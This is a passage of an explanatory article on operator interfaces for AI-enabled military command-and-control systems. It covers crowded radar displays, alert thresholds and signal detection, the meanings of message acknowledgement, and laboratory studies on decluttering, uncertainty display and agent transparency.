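# Operator interfaces for AI-enabled command-and-control systems: screen layout, alerts and message acknowledgement

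## What operators see and do in an AI-enabled command system

Command and control (C2) is the work of directing military forces by building a picture of the situation, deciding what to do, sending orders and checking that units carry them out. Much of this work now passes through software that collects reports from radars, aircraft, ships and soldiers, puts them on a map and carries messages between headquarters and units. In an AI-enabled C2 system, machine learning or a language model does part of the work by detecting, sorting and ranking objects, summarising reports or recommending an action. The operator is the person who reads the result and acts on it, such as a sailor at a radar console or a staff officer planning a brigade's next move. The operator and the software exchange information through the operator interface, which consists mainly of the screen, the alerts and the controls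 for sending and answering messages.

Much of the research comes from air defence, where crews once did by hand what software does now. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968) describes an early US system in which a radar operator watched a display of echoes for signs of movement and called out each aircraft's range and bearing to a plotter, who marked it on a large vertical board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces how computers took over such work in stages in the US Army. Missile Minder, an Army system of the 1970s, already recommended which weapons to use against which threats. Patriot, a missile system fielded in the early 1980s, put some of the decision logic into the weapon itself. The operator's job moved from working the controls to supervising an automated process. Hawley and his co-authors identify two recurrent problems with the new job: operators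 lose skills they no longer practise, and they lose situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next).

### One aircraft, from radar echo to reply

Suppose a destroyer is patrolling off a coast, with a civil air route overhead and two friendly fighters nearby. Its radar picks up an object 60 nautical miles away, closing at 500 knots. If the object holds its course, it will be over the ship in about seven minutes.

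The crew can conclude little from a single echo, so software links successive echoes into a track, the system's running record of one detected object. The screen shows the track as a symbol with a position, a course and an identity. But the software may lose an aircraft for a few sweeps and start a second track when the echo returns, or swap the histories of two aircraft whose paths cross. The operator then has to work out whether two symbols mean two aircraft, and the display doesn't help if it draws doubtful and firm tracks the same way. Keeping tracks continuous as one sensor hands over to another is still partly a human task. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* lists it among the duties of counter-drone crews, who must also tell birds from drones.

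Other units need the same track. US and NATO forces exchange tracks over Link 16, a jam-resistant radio network. According to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), the network divides every 12 seconds into 1,536 time slots and allots them by function, including surveillance, weapons coordination and air control. It has no central station whose loss would bring it down. This is useful in battle, but it also means a sender can't assume that a particular aircraft is still connected just because the network is working.

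The pooled tracks feed the common operational picture, the shared map of friendly, enemy and unknown forces. Every contributor adds symbols, and some will be clutter, meaning items that slow or spoil an operator's task because there are too many or they are badly arranged. A symbol that is vital to one operator can be clutter to another.

The AI now gives the track an identity and a priority. People used to make this judgement unaided, and *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies of how US Navy crews did it. The researchers identified 18 cues, and a crew member typically used between 6 and 13 of them. Six carried the most weight: the aircraft's origin, its response to an electronic identification query, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civil air route and its radar signature. Crew members began with a guess, such as "airliner", and compared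 the cues with what they would expect of an airliner. The researchers found no sign that anyone dropped the guess when a cue did not fit. Crew members reconciled the cue with the guess, and in about 36 per cent of such cases they offered an explanation.

The same team wrote a program to follow these steps. Its threat ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced operators, which put it within the spread of the experts' own answers but left about half the variation in their ratings unexplained. That program used hand-written rules, whereas a machine-learning classifier derives its rules from examples, and it is often hard to find out which cue decided the result. The interface can make this worse if a symbol simply turns red, because the operator cannot tell a near-certain identification from one that barely crossed the threshold. A precise figure may mislead too. Air defence officers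 told Liebhaber and Feher that they preferred "high", "medium" and "low" to a number, because a number implied an accuracy that the rating did not have.

The operator still has to notice the symbol. A typical combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew fights, had more than 20 consoles and up to eight interface formats, and crews wrote critical data by hand on a whiteboard or notepad. They were also responsible for every aircraft in their area, kept track of available resources, listened to voice circuits and prepared situation reports. Their mental workload was high even before anything unusual happened. In such a room, an operator can miss an aircraft if its symbol has the same colour and size as forty others, or if its altitude appears in a text panel far from the symbol.

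Nobody can watch every symbol, so the system raises an alert, a visual, audible or tactile signal that something needs attention. A miss occurs when a dangerous aircraft triggers no alert, and a false alarm occurs when a harmless one does, such as an airliner on its usual route. Lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, a trade-off that signal detection theory quantifies. It also risks alert fatigue, in which people respond slowly or not at all after many alerts that needed no action.

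The operator's decisions depend on how much the designers have automated. Hawley and his co-authors reproduce a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 4 the computer suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. The two levels may differ on the screen by only one line of text, but an operator who does nothing prevents the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6. An operator who confuses the two may fail to stop an attack on the ship, or may let the ship fire on an airliner.

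In this case the system suggests sending the two fighters for a closer look, and the operator agrees. The order goes out over the data link, and a few seconds later the word "delivered" appears beside it. This means the message has reached the aircraft's terminal, but the operator does not know whether the pilot has seen it, and there are perhaps five minutes left.

### Two meanings of acknowledgement

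In command software, "acknowledge" can mean two things. An operator acknowledges an alert by pressing a button on his or her own console, which usually silences it. The press is evidence that somebody saw the alert, or at least wanted to silence it. A recipient acknowledges a message by telling the sender that it has arrived. Designs that confuse the two cause problems. If a pilot clears an incoming-message alert and the software sends nothing back, the sender on the ship does not know whether the message arrived. If the software sends the click back as an answer, the sender may wrongly assume that the pilot has agreed to act on the message.

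Radio voice procedure has long distinguished between receiving a message, understanding it and agreeing to comply. In *ACP 125(G)*, the voice-procedure manual of the Combined Communications-Electronics Board (CCEB), which serves Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, ROGER means only that the last transmission was received satisfactorily. WILCO means that the addressee has received and understood the message and will comply. A sender uses ACKNOWLEDGE to ask the addressee to confirm receipt and understanding, and READ BACK to ask the addressee to repeat the whole transmission exactly as received.

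*Canceling Messages*, a US Navy training text, treats a radio message as delivered only when the sender has a receipt, and it distinguishes a receipt from an acknowledgement. In its example, one station sends a request and asks for an acknowledgement. The commanding officer at the other end wants time to consider it, so the radio operator answers ROGER at once and sends WILCO later, when the officer has decided that the station can comply. Only the commanding officer or an authorised representative can approve the WILCO. The Navy's definition of an acknowledgement includes being able to comply, while the CCEB's covers only understanding. A button labelled "Acknowledge" is therefore ambiguous unless its designers specify which meaning they intend.

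In digital messaging, a machine receipt is an automatic signal that a message reached the recipient's device, while an operator acknowledgement is a person's deliberate signal that they have seen, understood or accepted it. *Network Services* describes a US defence messaging service that was to deliver each message to every recipient or tell the sender why delivery had failed. NATO's STANAG 4406 standard provides for both delivery reports and read receipts, according to the software vendor Isode, but neither shows that the recipient understood the message.

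An order passes through six stages, and the sender needs different evidence for each.

| Stage | What has happened | What the sender can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The message has left the sender's device | The sender's own log |
| Delivered | It has reached the recipient's device | A machine receipt |
| Displayed | It has appeared on a screen, perhaps behind another window | Often nothing |
| Read | A person has looked at it | A read receipt, which may show only that someone opened it |
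| Accepted | Someone with the authority to do so has understood it and agreed to comply | WILCO or an equivalent operator acknowledgement |
| Carried out | The unit has done what the order required | A report, or visible movement on the shared map |

The operator on the destroyer should watch the fighters' track. If it turns towards the unknown aircraft, that is better evidence than any receipt that the fighters are acting on the message.

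Requiring a reply to every message creates another risk, because an enemy can intercept each reply or use it to locate the sender. The CCEB tells radio users to call only essential addressees so as to avoid unnecessary acknowledgements, and its manual includes a phrase, DO NOT ANSWER, that forbids a receipt. The manual also warns that a data message may repeat endlessly if no automatic acknowledgement comes back. Silence may therefore mean jamming, a dead radio, a busy pilot or an order not to reply. Civil aviation does have a rule for link failures. The FAA's *Data Link Communications* requires US controllers to resolve by voice any text messages to pilots that were still open when the link failed.

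For larger operations, armies check understanding in person through a confirmation briefing, in which subordinate commanders restate the mission, the commander's intent and their own tasks before they begin (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025). The briefing is slow, but it can reveal misunderstandings that a read receipt would not.

### What AI changes

These faults can all occur without AI, but Madison and colleagues expect AI to increase the pressure, because connected devices will produce more data and software will rapidly generate many possible courses of action for a staff to compare. Their paper makes a design argument, and its claims about future workload are predictions, although US soldiers have begun to use AI-enabled command software in exercises. AI can also shorten the list by filtering and summarising. The danger is then that the filter leaves out a report the operator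 needs, rather than that the operator overlooks it in a crowded list. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that even software that recommends nothing and only merges sensor data into a shared picture influences what commanders think, and so what they decide.

The outputs are also less certain than they look. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and data about combat is scarce. Language models can produce confident-sounding errors and false justifications for them. Some questions, such as what the enemy will do, have no certain answer however good the model is. An interface that presents every output the same way, in text and on the map, removes cues that might have led an operator to doubt one. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's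 output instead of checking it.

Automation is attractive in air defence largely because operators have so little time, but checking its output also takes time. Hawley and his co-authors accept that modern threats approach too fast for crews to manage without automatic processing. An operator can look at the six cues in seven minutes, but can do little more than agree in twenty seconds. The faster the system works, the less control an operator's approval may therefore represent. Madison and colleagues cite a widely used test of human control, under which a person who presses a button because a computer indicated it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise acceptable control.

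### Why a fault on the screen is a safety fault

In the late 1980s the crew of USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down, and the crew of USS Stark failed to recognise a real threat before it struck. Liebhaber and Feher report that these incidents made decision support a priority for the fleet, and that displays at the time were inadequate for combining and conveying tactical information. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft after the system misclassified their tracks.

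Poor communication has also led to deaths. Madison and colleagues attribute an American air attack on US Marines at Nasiriyah in 2003 partly to reliance on radio without face-to-face briefings. They list inadequate intelligence and poor communication among the causes of the 2015 US strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. Training, rules of engagement and haste all played some part in these events, so it would be wrong to blame any of them on a screen alone. But an interface that hides a cue, drops a warning or leaves an order in doubt removes one of the last chances to catch an error that began elsewhere.

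Every research approach to this problem has a weakness. Theory can predict the direction of an effect but seldom its size in a real command post. Laboratory experiments isolate causes, but often use simple tasks and people who have never stood a watch. Accident investigators study events with real stakes, but they have few cases and already know the outcome. In an operational test, ordinary military users try a system under realistic conditions and independent assessors judge it. This is closer to service use, but so much varies at once that it is hard to tell how much the interface contributed to a failure. Trials of AI tools and field exercises are recent and often small. Studies of redesign and training frequently rely on what users report, including their answers to the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Much of the strongest evidence also concerns older systems without modern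 AI. Its findings about attention and memory should carry over because the operators are still human, but error rates and crews' trust in a particular machine are much less likely to.

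## What theory predicts about crowded screens, alerts and unconfirmed messages

### Finding one symbol among many

The destroyer's operator had to notice one aircraft among forty similar symbols. Psychologists call this visual search. In a standard experiment, participants press one key if a target is on the screen and another if it is not, while the experimenter varies the number of items. Their response time rises roughly in a straight line:

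T = a + bN

N is the number of similar items and b is the time each one adds. The constant a is the time taken by everything that does not depend on N, such as noticing that the display has appeared and pressing the key.

Kieras and Meyer (2026), in *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, put the usual range of b at 0 to about 90 milliseconds per item. They model an experiment with displays of 3 to 18 items. Participants found a red bar among green bars equally fast however many green bars there were, but took longer to find a "2" among "5"s, all in calculator-style digits, with every "5" added. b was about twice as large when the target was absent, which fits the idea that people check half the items on average before finding a target and all of them before giving up. Misses also rose with the number of items, so a crowded screen makes search less accurate as well as slower.

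The slope gets much steeper when items are hard to tell apart and people check them one after another. Michaelsen, Janczyk and Liesefeld (2026), in *Estimating stimulus-processing time via position slopes in visual search*, had 32 students search a ring of small nested shapes in clockwise order. Each wrong shape added 289 milliseconds on average, or 383 if it contained an extra, irrelevant outline. At 289 milliseconds each, 39 wrong symbols would take about 11 seconds to check, compared with 2 seconds at 50 milliseconds each. In a second experiment, choosing among four keys instead of two added about 0.4 seconds to a and left b almost unchanged. Simplifying the symbols therefore saves time on every symbol the operator checks, rather than once per search as simplifying the buttons does.

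N can be smaller than the number of items on the screen. Wolfe (2016), in *Visual Search Revived*, gives the example of looking for a capital city in a list of words. If the reader knows that the capital is in black and half the words are in red, the slope halves. If only one word is black, the slope falls to zero. *Studying visual search without an eye tracker* had participants check one list against another, with the same content in every layout. They had to look in only one place when both lists were in the same order, among nine items when colour or column narrowed the search, and among up to 36 when the order was random. Few commanders would agree to delete most of the symbols from a map, but giving each kind of information a fixed position can have a similar effect on the search.

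Researchers disagree about why colour helps so much. In Wolfe's account, a few basic features such as colour and orientation guide attention from item to item. Kieras and Meyer reproduce the same data using only eye movements and the limits of peripheral vision: people can see colour far from where they are looking, but often not detailed shape, especially when other objects are close to it. Both accounts support colour coding, and the second also gives a reason to space symbols apart. Wolfe accepts that slopes alone can't show which explanation is right. Michaelsen and colleagues note that people sometimes stop early or recheck items, so b is not simply the time needed to process one item. The formula is better for comparing two layouts than for predicting how many seconds a search will take on a real ship.

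People who have found one target tend to miss a second. Wolfe (2025), in *Visual Search*, notes that this problem is important in reading medical images. An air defence operator who has just found one hostile aircraft may likewise miss its wingman.

### How many alerts are real

A correct alert saves the operator from having to search. Signal detection theory describes how often alerts will be correct. It assumes that the system gives each track a score, and dangerous tracks score higher on average, but their scores overlap with those of harmless tracks. The system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of dangerous tracks that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless tracks that do. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts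 a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A better sensor or classifier raises d′, but moving the threshold does not change it.

The operator sees alerts, not rates, and wants to know what share of them are real. If p is the share of all tracks that matter, the answer is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Suppose the system assesses 1,000 tracks an hour, 5 of them matter (p = 0.005), and each alert takes 20 seconds to check. The table compares two settings with nearly the same sensitivity (d′ of 3.3 and 3.2).

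| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Real alerts an hour | 4.75 | 4 |
| False alarms an hour | 49.75 | 9.95 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 29% |
| Expected misses an hour | 0.25 | 1 |
| Time spent checking, per hour | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |

When harmless tracks outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1, a system that classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly is wrong in about ten alerts out of eleven. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a similar example from medicine, a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it, and even physicians often give a far higher figure. The imbalance can be more extreme in computer security. *AI-Driven Security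 Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation where about one in 10,000 daily alerts related to a real attack.

A designer also cannot work out how often an alarm will sound from its false-alarm rate alone. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), which concerns audio warnings of hidden road hazards, rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of safe driving. These figures are rough because the recordings of safe driving lasted only about six minutes, but an operator can judge a limit stated in alarms per hour. At the low threshold in the table, an alert arrives every 66 seconds.

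Which setting is better depends on what the errors cost. The low threshold prevents 0.75 misses an hour at the price of about 40 extra false alarms, so it is the better of the two if a miss is more than 53 times as bad as a false alarm. More generally, the system should raise an alert when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous track as from a harmless one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

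and each cost includes the lost benefit of having got that track right. With bell-curve scores, the low threshold is the best possible when a miss is about 200 times as bad as a false alarm, and the high threshold when it is about 20 times as bad.

The low threshold is not necessarily right, even if an unnoticed missile seems much worse than 53 nuisance alerts, because the harm from a false alarm varies. Dismissing one takes the operator 20 seconds, but if the crew fires on an airliner in response to one, several hundred people could die. False alarms may also add to alert fatigue, whose effects experimenters have measured.

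Even a conscientious operator misses some real alerts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security analyst as a second detector that checks the automatic one's alerts. When the analyst can handle all the alerts rather than 12 per cent of them, the probability that a false alarm leads to action falls from 0.126 to 0.007. The probability of detection also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885, because the model assumes that the analyst recognises only 90 per cent of real attacks. An equally fallible operator at the low threshold would wrongly dismiss about one real alert every two hours, raising total misses from 0.25 to about 0.73 an hour. These figures come from assumed accuracies, not observations of analysts at work. Still, they show that a human check can add errors as well as remove them, and a designer who counts only the machine's misses will set the threshold too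 high or too low.

### What silence means

An operator who has sent an order and heard nothing also has a detection problem and must judge how likely it is that the order was lost.

Suppose 90 per cent of messages arrive, recipients answer 70 per cent of those in time, and every answer reaches the sender. Of 100 orders, 63 receive an answer and 37 do not. Ten of those 37 never arrived, so only 27 per cent of the unanswered orders were lost. A sender who repeats every unanswered order will send 27 of the 37 repeats to people who already have the order and may not have answered because they are busy.

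If the system also sends automatic receipts, and 90 per cent of them get through, no receipt will appear for the 10 lost orders or for 9 of the 90 that arrived. An order with no receipt therefore has a 53 per cent chance of having been lost. If the recipient has not answered either, the chance rises to 79 per cent, provided that receipts and answers fail independently. Jamming would make that assumption false, because it can stop both.

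The likely reason for a missing reply also depends on the state of the link. If only half of all messages arrive, and recipients answer the ones they receive as often as before, the chance that an unanswered order never arrived rises from 27 to 77 per cent. The screen shows "no reply" in both cases, so an operator can interpret it properly only if the display also shows how well the link is working and how quickly the recipient normally answers.

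A message can be delivered without being understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, study how people in conversation build common ground, the knowledge and beliefs they share and believe they share. They distinguish four states of a listener: not noticing that anyone spoke, noticing, hearing correctly and understanding. A machine can send a receipt even if the recipient hasn't noticed the message. A read-back shows that the recipient heard correctly, and a sensible next action is good evidence of understanding. None of the four states includes agreement to comply, which is why military radio also needs WILCO.

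According to Clark and Brennan, people work at understanding each other only until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. A routine weather update may need no answer, while an order to fire may justify a full read-back. People also try to keep their joint effort low, and requiring a click on every message, even a routine one, works against this. Operators would probably learn to click without reading, so their clicks would no longer show that a message had been read or understood.

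An acknowledgement is a message, so it seems to need an acknowledgement too. In conversation the chain ends quickly, because a relevant reply or continued attention shows understanding without separate confirmation. Over an unreliable link the chain may never end. The standard illustration is the two generals problem, in which two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may catch any messenger.

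1. General A sends a proposal to attack at dawn. Until an answer comes, A doesn't know that it arrived and will not attack alone.
2. General B receives the proposal but understands A's position, and so sends a confirmation.
3. B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that, and then A is in doubt again.

The sender of the last message cannot be sure that it arrived, however many messages get through. The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised this problem in 1978, and *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains that two generals can guarantee a joint attack only if they have common knowledge of the plan, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on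 without end. Each delivered message adds one layer of this knowledge, so no finite number of messages is enough. *Common knowledge revisited* states that under any rule that is certain to prevent a lone attack, neither general ever attacks.

The result rules out certainty but still allows confidence. If A sends three messengers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of getting through, at least one will arrive 99.9 per cent of the time. Most orders also do not require both sides to be certain. The ship's operator needs to know that the fighters are on their way, but the pilots can proceed without knowing that the operator knows. The limit matters most when units must act together and acting alone would be disastrous, for example when one unit lifts its fire as another advances.

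Halpern and Moses also point out that people can have common knowledge before they send any messages, as drivers do of what a red light means. Units can agree beforehand that anyone who has heard nothing by 05:00 will hold position. They then know what to do if no message arrives, though they may still be unsure whether one did. An announcement creates common knowledge when everyone hears it together, but not when each person is told privately. Two commanders may therefore see the same hostile symbol on their own screens without either knowing that the other has it.

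### Alerts for an operator who is already busy

The threshold formula treats the operator as equally available at all times. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, dispute this using the case of a fire control technician on watch in a submarine, who manages contacts and plans the use of weapons. In their concept, the technician also watches a cyber security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. Signs of a rootkit, software that hides an intruder, appear in the same list as an outdated printer and a full disk. The technician can fix some of the faults, but others must wait for a depot. Some alerts never clear because they come with the system as installed, so the technician learns to ignore the whole list, including signs of the rootkit.

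Software that chooses which alerts a person should review commonly ranks them by risk and by the AI's confidence. Conklin and colleagues propose also estimating the operator's load from data a submarine already records, so nobody would have to wear a sensor. A torpedo in the water, a man overboard, more than 15 contacts or three manoeuvres in the past hour would each indicate high load. They would separately estimate cyber exposure, which rises when the submarine's external communications are active. The system would hold back minor alerts during torpedo evasion with no outside connection and show more of them during a quiet communications window.

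This fits the threshold formula well. High load makes a false alarm more harmful, because it takes attention away from a torpedo, and this raises β. High exposure raises p, which lowers β. If p went from 0.005 to 0.02, the best threshold would fall by about a factor of four.

The danger is that the display stops showing alerts just when an intrusion would do most harm. Conklin and colleagues answer that high exposure would lower the threshold whatever the load, that the system would log every alert it handled alone, and that operators would have to review a sample. They are less specific about what happens when load and exposure are both high. The choice then depends on the importance of the alert and whether the crew can reach experts ashore, but they set no rule. They also treat connectedness as a single measure of both load and access to help, arguing that the conditions that burden the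 crew also cut it off. Yet their own rules rate running deep, where the submarine is often cut off, as low load, and periscope depth, where it may be able to communicate, as high.

The paper reports no experiment. It presents its central claim, that such data can predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis and states that the rules need calibration. The load estimate also covers the whole control room, so it would not show that one sailor has been awake for 20 hours.

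Holding alerts back conflicts with some design advice. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer 14 rules of thumb for software that works alongside people. They drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, first 8 people and then 13, but have not tested whether the rules improve performance. Two of the rules are that a display should organise data without reducing it, and that technology should be no more assertive than necessary. Their scale of assertiveness runs from mild, such as showing data neutrally, to strong, such as an interruption that must be acknowledged before work can continue. They class any filter as at least moderately assertive because it acts on a guess about what matters. They also argue that people need to see the surrounding data because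 automation can't reliably detect when its own model of the world is wrong. If a filter wrongly treats the rootkit as routine, it also removes the evidence that could have shown operators the mistake.

The submarine's list could partly satisfy both papers. If the software grouped all the alerts that never clear under one line with a count, the sailor would have far fewer items to search and could still open the group.

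### Predictions that experiments could test

Most of this theory comes from simple search tasks, cyber security, conversation and computer networks. None of it comes from measurements of crews using an AI-enabled C2 system. It does make predictions that could fail there:

1. Extra symbols will slow operators and cause misses mainly when they share the target's colour. Extra symbols in a colour that operators can ignore will do much less harm. If only the total count matters, deleting symbols is a better remedy than recolouring them.
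2. Putting a given kind of information in a fixed place will speed up search even if nothing leaves the screen.
3. When real threats become rarer, operators will trust alerts less, even though the detector is exactly as sensitive as before.
4. A higher threshold will catch more threats overall only if operators respond much better to the alerts that remain. With the settings in the table, a crew that acts on 80 per cent of real alerts at the low threshold must act on more than 95 per cent at the high one.
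5. Automatic receipts will cut needless repeats, from 27 to 9 per 100 orders on the figures above if senders repeat only when no receipt appears. They will not reduce misunderstandings, but read-backs will.
6. Data on a submarine's surroundings will predict mistakes in reviewing alerts better than the AI's confidence alone. If they add nothing, Conklin and colleagues accept that their proposal shrinks to the ranking by risk and confidence that it was meant to improve.

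## Laboratory experiments on screen layout and the display of AI output

### Dimming symbols on a crowded radar picture

A naval experiment gives some support to the prediction that extra symbols do little harm when operators can ignore them. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) had 27 experienced US Navy users monitor a crowded airspace in a realistic air defence simulation and respond to serious threats. An algorithm continuously rated every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Dimming made users' responses to threatening aircraft 25 per cent more timely than with an ordinary display. The benefit was greatest for threats in more peripheral locations, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimmed version.

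An algorithm like this uses a threshold to decide which aircraft to dim, so it can dim a dangerous one by mistake. That does not seem to have happened much, because dimming had very little effect on which aircraft the users judged to be threats. They distrusted the ratings and spot-checked them, which they could do because the algorithm dimmed symbols rather than deleting them. Designers also have to decide how readily the algorithm should dim an aircraft. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes a Navy experiment that compared medium and high cut-offs, and also compared two decluttered displays with a standard one.

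This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, since the participants knew the job and the experiment measured how promptly they acted. The algorithm ranked aircraft, as many AI-enabled C2 systems do. But people using an algorithm for the first time in an experiment have good reason to check it. A crew that has seen it get the answer right every day for six months may stop checking, and the 25 per cent gain would then come with a risk that the experiment did not measure.

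Users' preferences are weaker evidence about a screen layout than their response times. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Map Users, Less May Be More* summarises a review by the psychologist Mary Hegarty, who found that both lay people and experienced weather forecasters tend to choose complicated maps with irrelevant detail, although simpler maps are easier to use. Operators who can choose their own map layers may therefore display more detail than the task needs.

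### Time spent working the display

Taking information off one screen often means putting it on another, which the operator then has to open. Nuclear power plants faced this problem when they computerised their control rooms. In the older rooms, each gauge had a fixed place on a large panel, and operators walked along the panels to read the gauges. A computerised room may have hundreds or thousands of display pages, but an operator can see only a few at a time.

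O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, studied interface management, their term for finding pages, moving windows and arranging workstations. They found that this work takes attention away from monitoring and controlling the plant. They also found that operators under high workload do less of it, so they fail to retrieve information that may be important. Operators may therefore not open a page designed for emergencies when an emergency occurs.

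O'Hara and colleagues combined published research, interviews with specialists, visits to two nuclear plants and a chemical plant, and two simulator studies whose main subjects were alarms and computerised procedures. During the visits they had operators retrieve displays from different depths of the menu system, with tasks ranging from easy ones, such as opening a page directly below the top level, to hard ones, such as going from the bottom of one branch to the bottom of another. They also looked for ways operators reduced the burden, such as fetching a page before they needed it or keeping each display in the same part of the screen.

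None of this work involved combat or modern AI, but the jobs are similar because a plant operator also supervises an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong. A staff officer with a map, a chat window, a video feed and an AI assistant on two monitors has many windows to manage. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, since a reactor crew works on a plant it knows well and has no enemy trying to surprise it.

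### Showing how sure the classifier is

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) describes a test of two designs for a tactical map with AI-aided target recognition. One showed the uncertainty of each identification in a label. The other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the details. A military simulation moved forces around the map and paused at decision points so that the experimenters could assess the users' situation awareness.

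Users had the best situation awareness with the labels, probably because the labels showed all the relevant probabilities, whereas with the dots users had to look for them. The sample was small and the experiment tested only two ways of showing uncertainty, so this useful first result does not establish a general rule about labels.

Labels add clutter, so they probably stop being worthwhile on a busy enough map. In the ring-search experiment by Michaelsen and colleagues, an irrelevant outline added 94 milliseconds to each shape a person checked. If each label added the same delay, a complete search of 40 labelled targets would take nearly four seconds longer. If pointing at a dot takes 1.5 seconds longer than glancing at a label, the labels save time once the operator needs details of three or more targets per search. These figures are only illustrative, and they assume that the operator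 will point at a dot whenever they need its details, which the nuclear-plant research suggests busy operators often don't do.

Displays can show uncertainty through the appearance of an icon instead of a number. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, review an experiment in which participants had to tell hostile icons, drawn as a skull and crossbones, from friendly ones, drawn as a dove. Some displays showed uncertainty by degrading the picture, some by printing a probability, and some by both. Participants identified the icons better with the degraded pictures alone than with displays that included probabilities. The air defence officers interviewed by Liebhaber and Feher likewise preferred "high", "medium" and "low" to a figure. The result for labels addressed a separate question, whether people should have to uncover the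 information.

Cha and colleagues also describe a prototype for identifying threats in air traffic. It marked uncertain positions with red circles and showed the uncertainty of sensor data by the thickness of a line. Users who saw these marks needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification than users who did not. In a related experiment, operators trusted a decision aid more when it showed how likely its suggested identity was to be right, which is an improvement only if the suggestions are reliable.

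### Showing an agent's reasons

A probability does not show the operator why the software reached its conclusion. The US Army Research Laboratory tested displays of an agent's reasoning in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015). The agent was a simulated robot that travelled with an infantry squad. Forty-five college students, 15 for each of three displays, monitored the robot's progress and answered questions about it.

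The first display showed only the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications, using green, yellow and red icons. The second added map zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground could reduce those resources, and zones where conditions were favourable. The zones showed the students why the robot's condition was changing. The third added a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of its journey and used fainter symbols for anything uncertain.

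The extra information made little difference to situation awareness. On the four questions in the main comparison, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 per cent correct. The displays differed significantly in an overall statistical test, but not on any single question in follow-up comparisons. Workload was also similar, at 38, 37 and 41 on the NASA-TLX scale of 0 to 100.

The gap was much larger on a question about why the robot had lost resources, with 31 per cent correct on the first display, 86 on the second and 79 on the third. The first display didn't show the reasons, so Boyce and colleagues considered the question unfair to its users and excluded it from the comparison of all three groups.

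On one trust questionnaire, the average score rose from 57.2 to 60.7 among students who saw the reasons without the forecast, and fell slightly in the other two groups. Scores on a second questionnaire moved in the same directions, but the differences between the groups could easily have been chance (p = .677). The students' answers about which parts of the screen were useful are more informative. With the second display, 11 of the 15 students named the zones. With the third, only 3 did, while 12 named the basic status icons and nobody named the forecast or the uncertainty marks. Adding a forecast seems to have drawn students' attention away from the explanation. Groups of 15 are too small to settle this, and Boyce and colleagues describe the work as better suited to a pilot study. No soldiers took part, and the students only watched the robot, so the experiment could not test whether a better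 explanation leads to better decisions.

Reasons were more useful when participants had to make a decision. In two experiments by Cha and colleagues, university participants planned missions for unmanned vehicles defending a coastal base. In each two-minute trial, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a slightly worse alternative. Participants also received news that the agent did not have, such as reports about the weather or the state of a road. In three of every eight trials, this news made plan B the better choice, so a participant who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

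In the first experiment, participants performed better when the display showed the agent's reasons as well as its plan. Adding forecasts and uncertainty marks raised trust but brought little further improvement in performance. The designers then put both plans on the same scales so that participants could compare them directly, and added text explaining the cause of any uncertainty. In the second experiment, uncertainty information improved performance, but the benefit may have come from the explanation, for example that nobody had checked the road by the east gate, rather than from the mark itself.

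These experiments are directly relevant to automation bias because participants had to notice that a sensible recommendation was based on incomplete facts. An operator who can see those facts may notice what is missing. However, the experiments used simplified screens suited to inexperienced people, and Cha and colleagues warn that the amount of information on the later interface might harm decision-making.

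### Directing a commander's eyes

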